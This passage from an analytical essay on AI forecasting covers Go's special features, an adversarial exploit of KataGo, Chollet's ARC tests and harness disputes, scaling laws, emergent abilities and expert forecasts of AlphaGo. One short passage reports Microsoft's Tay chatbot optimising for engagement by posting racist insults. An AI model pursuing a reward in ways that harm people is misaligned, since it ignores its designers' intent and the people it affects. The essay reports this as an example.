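The argument also goes too far if people apply it to every success. Some early successes do lead to broader progress, and the monkey comparison offers no way to recognise them in advance. GPT-3 was on Mitchell's list beside Deep Blue and Watson, yet the models that now write software and research reports descend directly from it. If a method is nearing its limits, extra effort should bring smaller and smaller gains, or skill at the original task should not help with others. Checking for those signs takes measurements over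 time and across tasks, which a single victory in Go or anything else cannot provide.

### What Go has that most work lacks

A program playing Go avoids several problems that it would face almost anywhere else. Most of the features in the table below come from Quanta Magazine's reporting in 2018, when researchers were trying to apply AlphaZero's methods outside games.

| Feature of Go | What it spares the program | Where the feature is missing |
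|---|---|---|
| Full information | Guessing at hidden facts | Diagnosing an illness, negotiating a contract |
| A limited list of separate moves | Choosing among endless possible actions | Moving a robot's arm, writing an essay |
| A perfect simulator | Practising in the real world | Driving in bad weather, screwing on a bottle cap |
| A quick, exact score | Deciding what counts as success | Driving safely, promptly and legally all at once |
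| An equally strong opponent on demand | Finding practice of the right difficulty | Most tasks that people do alone |

In Go, the score measures what the designers want, but in open-ended work it may not. A program optimizes whatever its designers reward, even when that produces results they would hate. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to engage people. Tay learned to post racist insults because they were very engaging, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

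These features have not proved equally important. Hidden information was less of a barrier than it had seemed. In January 2017 the poker program Libratus, which also learned by playing against itself, finished a 20-day competition $1.7 million ahead of four professionals. The video game StarCraft II, in which players see only the areas where they have soldiers, was still beyond AI a year later, but DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019. Both games still offered an exact simulator and a definite winner, which suggests that AI's success depended mostly on these two features.

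Bengio told Quanta Magazine that having a perfect model of an environment is very different from having to estimate one, especially when the environment is complicated. Robotics is an example. According to Chelsea Finn, who researches robot arms, a simulation can teach an arm basic physics but misses the details of how surfaces touch, so the arm also needs practice on real objects.

All this limits what AlphaGo's method could do, but it does not limit other methods. Language models avoided most of the problems in the table. They needed no simulator of the world because people had already written a great deal about it, and no opponent because predicting the next piece of text gave them something to learn from on every line. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, suggested to the magazine that programs might learn conversation by talking to themselves, but OpenAI's great success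 later came from training on text that people had written. The special features of Go therefore gave good reason to doubt that AlphaGo's descendants would write essays, but little reason to doubt that some other program would.

The list has become useful again since developers began training language models with verifiable rewards. They chose mathematics and programming for this training, much as someone reading the list in 2018 would have guessed. Experiments are needed to determine whether the training also improves the models' work on tasks that no program can check.

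### A program that beats champions and loses to an amateur

Even at Go, a program's skill can be narrower than its results suggest. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best Go programs, using a plan that researchers had developed by studying such programs for weaknesses. He slowly surrounded one of the program's groups of stones with a large loop while playing elsewhere to draw its moves away, and the program didn't respond to the danger until it was too late.

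In *David beats Go-liath*, the scientist and AI sceptic Gary Marcus writes that the research began when Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues set up by hand a board position that KataGo completely misjudged. KataGo is a leading Go program that learned largely by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. Once they knew it had such blind spots, Gleave said, "finding an attack wasn't that hard". The attack works badly against a strong human, who sees what is happening. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worked with Gleave, thought the result showed that people had been far too quick to call these machines superhuman.

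Self-play probably helps explain the weakness. A program that practises against copies of itself meets only opponents with the same blind spots, so it can play millions of games without an opponent exploiting them. Marcus concludes more broadly that nobody can be sure such systems will generalise to new circumstances.

That goes a little further than the evidence. Pelrine's wins depended on a deliberate search for a flaw, and these programs remain much stronger than any person against opponents who play normally. The wins also don't change how quickly AlphaGo Zero learned. But they do undermine an inference people often make without noticing, from "this program beats every champion" to "this program understands Go". If that inference can fail within one game with fixed rules, a win at Go is even weaker evidence of understanding in unfamiliar surroundings.

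### Chollet's argument about bought skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet explained why high skill need not indicate intelligence at all. A developer can raise a program's score by building in knowledge of the task or by giving it more practice. With enough of either, the developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task, and the score then reveals more about what went into the program than about how it would cope with something new. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. In outline, his formula averages the following quantity over many tasks:

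difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience).

The numerator is large when the system's past experience helps little with the task. The denominator grows with the knowledge its designers built in and the amount it has practised. If two students earn the same mark, one after ten practice papers and the other after a thousand, the first scores higher on Chollet's measure.

AlphaGo Zero, which impressed Yudkowsky by needing no human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training. A person who played five games a day for 30 years would play about 55,000. By Chollet's measure, DeepMind had replaced skill drawn from human games with skill drawn from massive self-play, and the program could still only play Go. Chollet made a similar point about OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which had practised for the equivalent of tens of thousands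 of years. Ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

A good reply is that skill acquired through extensive training is still useful. An employer who needs a report cares about its quality and price, not how many documents the writer read first. A language model can also use what it learned in pretraining for thousands of different tasks, whereas AlphaGo Zero's practice games taught it only Go. Chollet's argument therefore doesn't settle how useful such systems can become. It does imply that they should do badly on tasks where their training gives them little help, and he designed a test to check this.

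### How the ARC tests fell

Chollet called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule, such as "fill in every enclosed area", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising old ones should be little help.

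For five years the results matched what Chollet expected. Programs scored 20% at first and still only 34% when he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize for solving the test in 2024. At the time, ARC Prize, which runs the contest, called the test "easy for humans and impossible for modern AI" and said progress was slowing. By the end of the year OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5%, although Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* notes that it needed a great deal of computing power.

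Chollet had argued on a podcast that language models were a dead end on the way to general intelligence. According to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he thought OpenAI had delayed general AI by five to ten years by drawing money away from other ideas. But o3's performance on his own test now counts against the claim that language models are a dead end, since o3 is a language model that reasons step by step. His claim that plain text prediction was not enough has held up better. ARC Prize (2025) says AI "moved beyond pure memorization" in late 2024, when such reasoning models arrived.

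ARC Prize introduced a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The best entry in that year's contest solved 24% of them at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Commercial systems, which could spend more, did better. ARC Prize verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54%, at $30 a puzzle, for a system that Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

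ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best of the leading models scored 0.50% at launch. Two models released soon afterwards scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Six months after the launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

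| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024, contest launch | Best so far | 34% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best leading model | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

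A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what information carries over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes down. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard arrangement in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, but it solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that a fair comparison between companies requires the same conditions for all of them. ARC Prize has published both figures since September.

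The choice of harness matters more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness, 62.7%. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that spread widely at the launch, because the two models had used different harnesses. Only Astra's 62.7% is comparable with Sol's score. There is a case for using the higher figure to compare a model with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago.

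Astra was efficient as well as successful. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players took on each level. In OpenAI's harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. It says that efficiency still separates people from brute-force programs, but that the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

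This is the strongest evidence against the sceptical reading of Chollet's argument, in which language models can only repeat what they have practised. But it is incomplete, because ARC Prize counts only the experience a player gains inside each game, while Chollet's formula also includes everything learned beforehand. Astra's prior learning includes an immense amount of text and possibly practice on similar puzzles, since some of the ARC-AGI-3 games are public. A person also starts with years of experience, but of a very different kind and quantity.

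In another experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code, and the model wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' movements, and checked the predictions against what happened. Hanson may have been right that hard problems require complicated combinations of simple tools, but he did not foresee that a general system might combine them itself.

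OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that users were complaining of faults. Its predecessor had already scored 99.9% in one harness, so the new score is little evidence of further progress unless it came from the standard harness. OpenAI also claims gains on tests of professional work, but the AI commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, found the model more intelligent and in many ways less useful than before, and kept using a competitor's model.

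ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, and again when Astra came close to a perfect score, that such a score would not prove general intelligence. It called Astra's result a large step in what the best models can do, but described the games as having a "tightly bounded scope and format", with fixed mechanics and goals, unlike the open-endedness of the real world. The player does not know the goal at the start, but the designers do, and a computer can tell at once whether the player has reached it. A researcher choosing what to study has no designer who already knows the answer. ARC Prize says it is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

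## The view that scaling trends, not games, made language models foreseeable

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in 2017 about what a Go program showed, but some people think that was the wrong place to look for signs of ChatGPT. Language models came from a separate line of work, in which networks learned to predict human-written text. Researchers could measure how steadily the prediction error shrank as the networks grew. On this view, anyone who wondered in early 2020 whether programs would soon write decent essays should have studied those measurements and could have ignored AlphaGo.

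### What a model can learn by predicting text

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a full early account of this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3. The essay measures a model's error as the average surprisal of the next character, in bits. A model that treats all 256 possible values of a character as equally likely has an error of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings the error down to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. The error falls below 3 bits once the model learns which words tend to appear together. At about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, while the error for people is around 0.7 bits.

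The later lessons matter more to a reader but reduce the error less. Suppose a sentence introduces a woman called Janelle and then needs a pronoun. A model that always picks "she" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Tracking whether someone in a story is still alive reduces the error even less. Gwern's "pretraining thesis" is that the remaining gap between a good model and a person consists mostly of such abilities, including common sense, causal reasoning and following an argument. A model that keeps getting better at prediction would eventually have to learn them.

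Gwern admitted that this argument had never seemed convincing before GPT-3. It describes what nearly perfect prediction would require, but a real network might need more text than exists, or use up its capacity on facts and style. Only experiments could show how close a network would come to perfect prediction at a price somebody would pay.

The essay also defends a broader claim, the "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have a design that can make use of more computing power, they can simply train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then appear because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data. Gwern thought that OpenAI believed this and that DeepMind held a weaker version, in which researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind and can then enlarge it. If this outsider's reading of DeepMind's strategy was right,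 the laboratory with the best game-playing programs had less reason to build GPT-3.

### How steadily the error fell

The main measurements came from OpenAI in January 2020, four months before it announced GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. As long as a model also had enough data and a suitable size, its error followed a simple formula, called a scaling law:

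L = a × C^(−b).

L is the average surprisal of the next token, C is the computing power used in training, and a is a constant that depends on the text and how the model divides it into tokens. The exponent b was about 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues measured L in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Ten times as much computing cuts the error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day's work for a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second. Gwern applied the curve that OpenAI had fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller versions, L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), and got an error of 1.73 nats. With ten times the computing, the same curve gives 1.55 nats, and the model's typical probability for the token that actually comes next would rise from about 18% to 21%. Halving the error would take at least a million times as much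 computing.

These are small returns for the money, but they are very regular. The formula is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the measurements followed such lines over more than six orders of magnitude. The design of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold had little effect on the error, so a forecaster did not have to predict new designs. The error on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia articles, also fell roughly in parallel with the error on the training text.

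GPT-3 was a good test of the trend. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) extended the trend by two orders of magnitude and found at most a slight departure from it. The constants that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020 give an error of about 1.76 nats for GPT-3's computing budget, very close to the 1.73 from the GPT-3 paper's own curve. The match is partly luck, because the two curves describe different collections of text, but someone who knew the budget could have made a good estimate in advance.

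Nobody had a solid theory of why the line was straight, and it could not stay straight forever, because even a perfect predictor would sometimes get the next word wrong. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own formulas would give contradictory predictions at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used more than a third of that, so its success did not show that the trend would continue much further.

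Part of their practical advice also failed to last. They recommended using most of any extra computing power for larger models rather than more data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to models such as GPT-3. Their formulas imply about one token of text per parameter at the point where the formulas break down. The later Chinchilla scaling laws favoured about 20 tokens per parameter.

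In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters fall on a nearly straight trend line, but its 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, is noticeably off that line on many kinds of text. Either Gopher had trained on too little data or the trend was bending. The later Chinchilla result makes the first explanation more likely, but a forecaster in 2021 could not have been sure.

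### Who expected this, and when

The January 2020 paper is the clearest dated evidence that anyone expected larger models to keep improving. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote it and guided the project. Ilya Sutskever and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on drafts. All three were insiders at OpenAI, which was about to announce GPT-3. But some of the evidence had been public for longer. Kaplan and colleagues cite research from 2001 that found power laws relating performance to the amount of data, and Gwern mentions a scaling paper from the Chinese company Baidu in 2017, the year of AlphaGo Zero.

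Most of the evidence that Amodei, Sutskever or Christiano expected GPT-3 before 2020 comes from what people said afterwards. In a late 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about how much credit each camp deserved, Yudkowsky said Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction" about GPT-3, but did not say what it was or when Amodei made it. Ngo remembered Christiano being optimistic about language during a visit to OpenAI in the summer of 2018. Ngo did not know how far the company had got with GPT-2 by then, so Christiano may have been reacting to unpublished results.

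Gwern quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas for large neural networks already existed, and that people lacked data, computing power and the "conviction" that the combination would work. This is also a recollection, and in 2018 Sutskever publicly suggested self-play as a way to learn conversation.

Christiano put a more specific forecast on record in late 2021, during an argument with Yudkowsky. He expected that over the next ten years developers would train powerful systems mostly to imitate what people do over short periods, and then fine-tune them with much smaller amounts of feedback on longer tasks. He said he had long expected this, and that it was why he became interested in language models. Yudkowsky objected that it was not enough to say afterwards that GPT-3 had been unsurprising. The objection is fair for GPT-3, which was 18 months old by then, but Christiano made his forecast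 about a year before ChatGPT was released. Developers have since trained assistants and agents in the order he described. It is less certain whether the feedback stage will remain much smaller than the imitation stage, and the ten-year period runs until 2031.

Gwern was unusually frank about being surprised. Other companies' large models had seemed to show that the gains were fading, and Gwern had expected that further growth might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion and was still on the line. To the question of whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, that this would happen where it did, the essay answers, "Not that I know of." (The online essay contains later edits, including a note from October 2025, so some of its wording may not date from 2020.)

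Specialists who discussed GPT-3 at a workshop were surprised too. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. One of them compared the steadiness of the scaling trend to a law of physics. They could accept that the model's error would keep falling and still be surprised by what it could do.

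### Why falling error does not reveal which abilities will appear

A forecaster who correctly predicts an error of 1.73 nats still does not know whether the model can add, translate or write a program. GPT-3's error was only about a quarter lower than GPT-2's. Gwern wrote that it had halved, but he appears to have compared bits for GPT-2 with nats for GPT-3. Yet GPT-3 could learn many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 could barely do. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this problem, pointing out that an economy's smooth growth does not show which inventions lie behind it.

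*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, developed the objection. Its co-authors included Amodei, Kaplan and Tom Brown, who had worked on the scaling laws, so some of the people who trusted the trend most were also saying how little it revealed. They argued that a model's average error can fall smoothly while its success at one task jumps, just as average temperatures over a season are easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day.

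Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the full model 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing would give 25%. The full model scored 60%.

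Open-ended use adds another difficulty. People can ask a language model for anything, and some of its abilities remain unknown until a user happens to try them, so forecasters can't extrapolate scores for abilities that nobody has thought to test. The fantasy game AI Dungeon, for example, ran on GPT-3, and players soon found that they could get it to discuss any subject they liked.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extending the trend in small models' scores would not predict its abrupt appearance. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that these jumps could come from the way researchers mark the answers, since marking each answer only as right or wrong hides partial progress. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews their argument.

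The addition results show how much this can matter. If every answer has three digits and the model's chance of getting one digit right does not depend on the others, the scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% for whole answers correspond to under 22%, 43% and 93% for single digits. The improvement is still large, but it looks much less sudden, and a researcher who had counted correct digits would have seen it coming much earlier.

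Counting partial progress does not always remove the jump. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Besides counting correct answers, they recorded the probability each model gave to the right choice and the squared error of its probabilities. All three measures began to improve only after the model's prediction error dropped below a certain level. They therefore proposed defining emergence by prediction error rather than model size.

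Schaeffer and colleagues explained some of the jumps, but their explanation only helps forecasters who pick the right finer measure before the ability appears. It also helps the model's users little, because an accountant, for example, has little use for a total with two of its three digits right. Forecasters can't use Du and colleagues' threshold to predict an ability before some model has crossed it, but after that researchers can look for the same ability in other models with a similar error.

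### How well researchers can now predict test scores

Since 2025 several groups have measured how predictable scores on particular tests are, and their results seem to conflict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, got worse, went up and down, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. Small changes in the set-up also affected the trends. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

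A group at Apple reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used almost the same formula for accuracy as Kaplan and colleagues had used for error:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants for each test. They fitted it to smaller training runs and then predicted the scores of models that had used up to 6.7 times as much computing. Their average error on twelve tests was 2 percentage points, although it was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

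The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models consistently and made fairly short-range forecasts. They also fitted the formula without runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy. This is sensible, but it excludes the case that worried Ganguli and colleagues, in which every small model fails and a large one suddenly succeeds.

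van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to handle that case. If a small model cannot solve any of the problems, they give it part of a worked solution and see whether it can finish. Its score rises smoothly as the hint gets longer, and a longer hint has much the same effect as a larger model. In simplified form, their law is

accuracy = σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃),

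where H is the amount of help, the β values are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. They fit the law to small models with various amounts of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do alone.

In one test, a study used only models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. The prediction was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%, while a standard scaling law's was 13 points too low. The study's method helps most on hard tests where the smallest models score zero, which is the main case it examines.

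| Forecast | Tests | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, up to 6.7 times more computing | 12 common tests | 2.0 (mean) |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, standard scaling laws | GSM8K and two harder tests | 21 (median) |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, with hints | The same | 4.3 (median) |

A neural network can also learn to make the forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one that predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its errors on individual tokens. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network's predictions don't have to follow a particular formula, which helps when some scores level off or fall.

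All of these methods predict the scores of models whose training the researchers know in detail. The companies with the strongest models rarely publish those details, so Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the best scores from public information. They tested six methods on 38 models by forecasting from earlier dates, and found typical errors of 8 to 20 points. The two best methods used a model's release date rather than the computing power used to train it. A later date reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the result suggests that forecasters need to follow more than scale.

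A model's performance also depends on the software around it. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. It scored about 33% with their simple set of tools, while the best published system using the same model scored 62%. A scaling law for the model alone could not have predicted that difference.

Predictions of test scores have clearly improved since 2022, but almost entirely for bounded tasks. Each method needs a fixed test and a score, and methods that give the model hints also need worked solutions. These exist for mathematics contests but not for unsolved research questions, so nobody can give a small model half of the answer to such a question and measure how much that helps.

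### What GPT-3 means for the 2017 debate

GPT-3 counts against the strongest conclusion that people drew from AlphaGo Zero, that AI could do better by discarding what humanity had learned. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes of text, nearly all of it written by people. The arguments, stories and computer code in that text came from the slow cultural accumulation that Hanson thought important. A language model trained from scratch only on its own output would have had no way to learn English or economics.

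But GPT-3 learned this knowledge with one fairly uniform network and one training goal, whereas Hanson expected a combination of hand-assembled tools. It learned a great deal, if often superficially, from a single training run, which supports Yudkowsky's 2017 view that an AI could quickly learn what people learn from one another. He was wrong to dismiss accumulated human skill, but he had good reason to doubt that it would keep people ahead for long.

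In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", the expectation that larger versions of existing designs would keep gaining abilities. He thought this view was close to Christiano's. But he did not believe that a GPT-style model with about 2,000 times as many parameters would match a person. He thought GPT-3 was broad but shallow, and could rearrange scientific sentences without being able to do science. A smooth trend did not reassure him, because he expected AI to pass through sudden thresholds, as he believed humanity had with language or culture.

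How strongly GPT-3 supports one man's view over the other's depends on the probability each would have given it in advance, and neither seems to have recorded one. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence, Yudkowsky could not think of any in particular and said his view of the future did not usually allow them. That position is consistent, but it means GPT-3 could neither confirm nor refute much of what he believed.

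AlphaGo Zero is still relevant on the scaling view. Gwern lists its successor AlphaZero among the "blessings of scale", cases where a simple network does better just because it is larger and trains on more data. Someone who had never seen a scaling curve could reasonably have taken the Go result as a hint that the same would happen elsewhere. But the Go result added little once there were scaling curves for language, because those curves measured progress on language directly.

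Go does provide some evidence about timing. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computing, roughly half as much as GPT-3 used three years later. So by 2017 one laboratory could already afford computing on nearly that scale, and had used it on a board game.

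## Whether AlphaGo itself was a surprise

In early 2016 Hassabis told a conference that AlphaGo's victory over the European champion had come "a decade earlier than most experts in the field were predicting", according to Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. Some experts had predicted that it would take ten years, but others, including Hassabis, had named dates much closer to the actual one.

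### What people had predicted by 2015

Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, argued in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that someone could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years. He planned to repeat the approach that had beaten Kasparov, with shortcuts for skipping hopeless lines of play and chips fast enough to examine 100 trillion positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Hsu had a low opinion of the main alternative, Monte Carlo search, in which early programs judged a move by playing many random games from it and counting the wins. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later, within the time Hsu had predicted, but it did so with a form of Monte Carlo search guided by neural networks. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, ran only about 4,000 simulations a second.

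Monte Carlo Go programs improved quickly from about 2005. According to Brundage's March 2016 analysis, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and projected that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Progress then slowed. In 2014 IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* rated the best programs as very strong amateurs. One of them, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional, but only with a four-stone head start. Even so, Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who co-wrote the article, thought it plausible that a program would soon beat the top players. Ten years earlier he had thought it would not happen in his lifetime.

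The best-known forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. For the 2014 Wired article *The Mystery of Go*, Alan Levinovitz asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz suspected that even ten years was too optimistic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate in his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year. Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or grade, a year, and he wrote that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. A reader of a blog that excerpted Levinovitz's article also guessed ten years, but warned that the date was hard to predict because so little money went into Go research.

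In February 2015 Hassabis gave a talk in Cambridge. The next day Charles Matthews, who had taught him Go when he was a student there, wrote on a Go forum, in *Go and AI*, that Hassabis expected Go to be a solved problem for AI by about 2016. DeepMind's program apparently already played at about Matthews's own level, 3-dan amateur. Matthews later explained that the wording was his, and that he took "solved" to mean what Deep Blue had achieved in chess. Other forum members did not believe the prediction, and one wrote that anybody who made such statements about 2016 "does not know what he is talking about". Around the same time Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a simple form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

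These forecasts put the event between 2015 and about 2024. Hassabis's forecast was very close, but he had seen results that nobody outside DeepMind could see. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey on the question, so there is no good evidence of what "most experts" expected.

### The disclosure in January and the match in March

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil in October 2015. The match was private, and the public learned the result only on 27 January 2016, when *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced it. Forecasts from before and after that date show how much the news changed people's minds.

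The forecasting website Metaculus had opened a question on 22 December, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015), which a win against any professional would settle. The median answer rose from around 30% before the disclosure to 90% afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) uses this change to measure how unexpected the result was. It attributes the remaining 10% to doubts about whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count, although a match played in October 2015 could hardly settle a question about 2016.

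We can use the numbers to roughly compare January and March. If forecasters give an event a 30% chance, and a piece of news would raise that to 90%, they cannot consistently give the news more than a one-in-three chance of arriving, because a third of 90% is already 30%. By this reckoning, the disclosure had a surprisal of at least 1.6 bits.

By the eve of the match against Lee in March, the median forecast on Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning. The forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) was 65%, and had been fairly steady since early February. AlphaGo's victory therefore had a surprisal of only about 0.6 bits. Forecasters were more surprised that Lee won a game. After he lost the first two, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance, and he won one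 of the three.

| Event | Crowd forecast | Surprisal when it happened |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats a professional in 2016, before the disclosure | About 30% | 1.7 bits |
| The same event, after the disclosure | 90% | 0.2 bits |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, eve of the match | 64–65% | 0.6 bits |
| Lee wins at least one of the last three games | 25% | 2.0 bits |

The 30% is an imperfect measure of what people had expected from Go programs. The question covered a single year, so someone confident of success by 2018 could still have given a low probability. But Hassabis had hinted at a breakthrough before the question opened, so the forecasters may have been less surprised than people who had not heard the hint.

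Researchers' comments also suggest that most of the surprise came in January, when the October match was disclosed. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected their reactions. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that her field had expected the day to come, but not "so soon". Toby Manning, who refereed the match, told Scientific American that he had expected Fan Hui to win and that people had thought professional-level play was another ten years or so away. Once researchers knew the result, they quickly revised their views about the next match. Stuart Russell told Conn that he could not confidently predict that humans would stay ahead much longer, and Bart Selman thought superhuman play was now quite likely within reach.

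The shock for Go players came in March. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (Uberdude, 2016), a poll on the forum where Matthews had posted, 71% of 113 voters picked Lee, 20% picked AlphaGo, and the rest thought it too close to call. These shares don't measure how confident the voters were, since someone who gave Lee a 55% chance would also have voted for him. But according to Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia, top professionals, including Lee, had been confident of an overwhelming human victory. Lynn wrote after the second game that the shock in Go circles was "palpable".

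The professionals had judged AlphaGo by the games it played in October, when it was clearly weaker than Lee. The user who started the poll saw that it could have improved since then. AlphaGo had gone from about 3-dan amateur to beating a professional in eight months, and nobody outside DeepMind knew how much it would improve in another five.

### How much of the jump Brundage could explain

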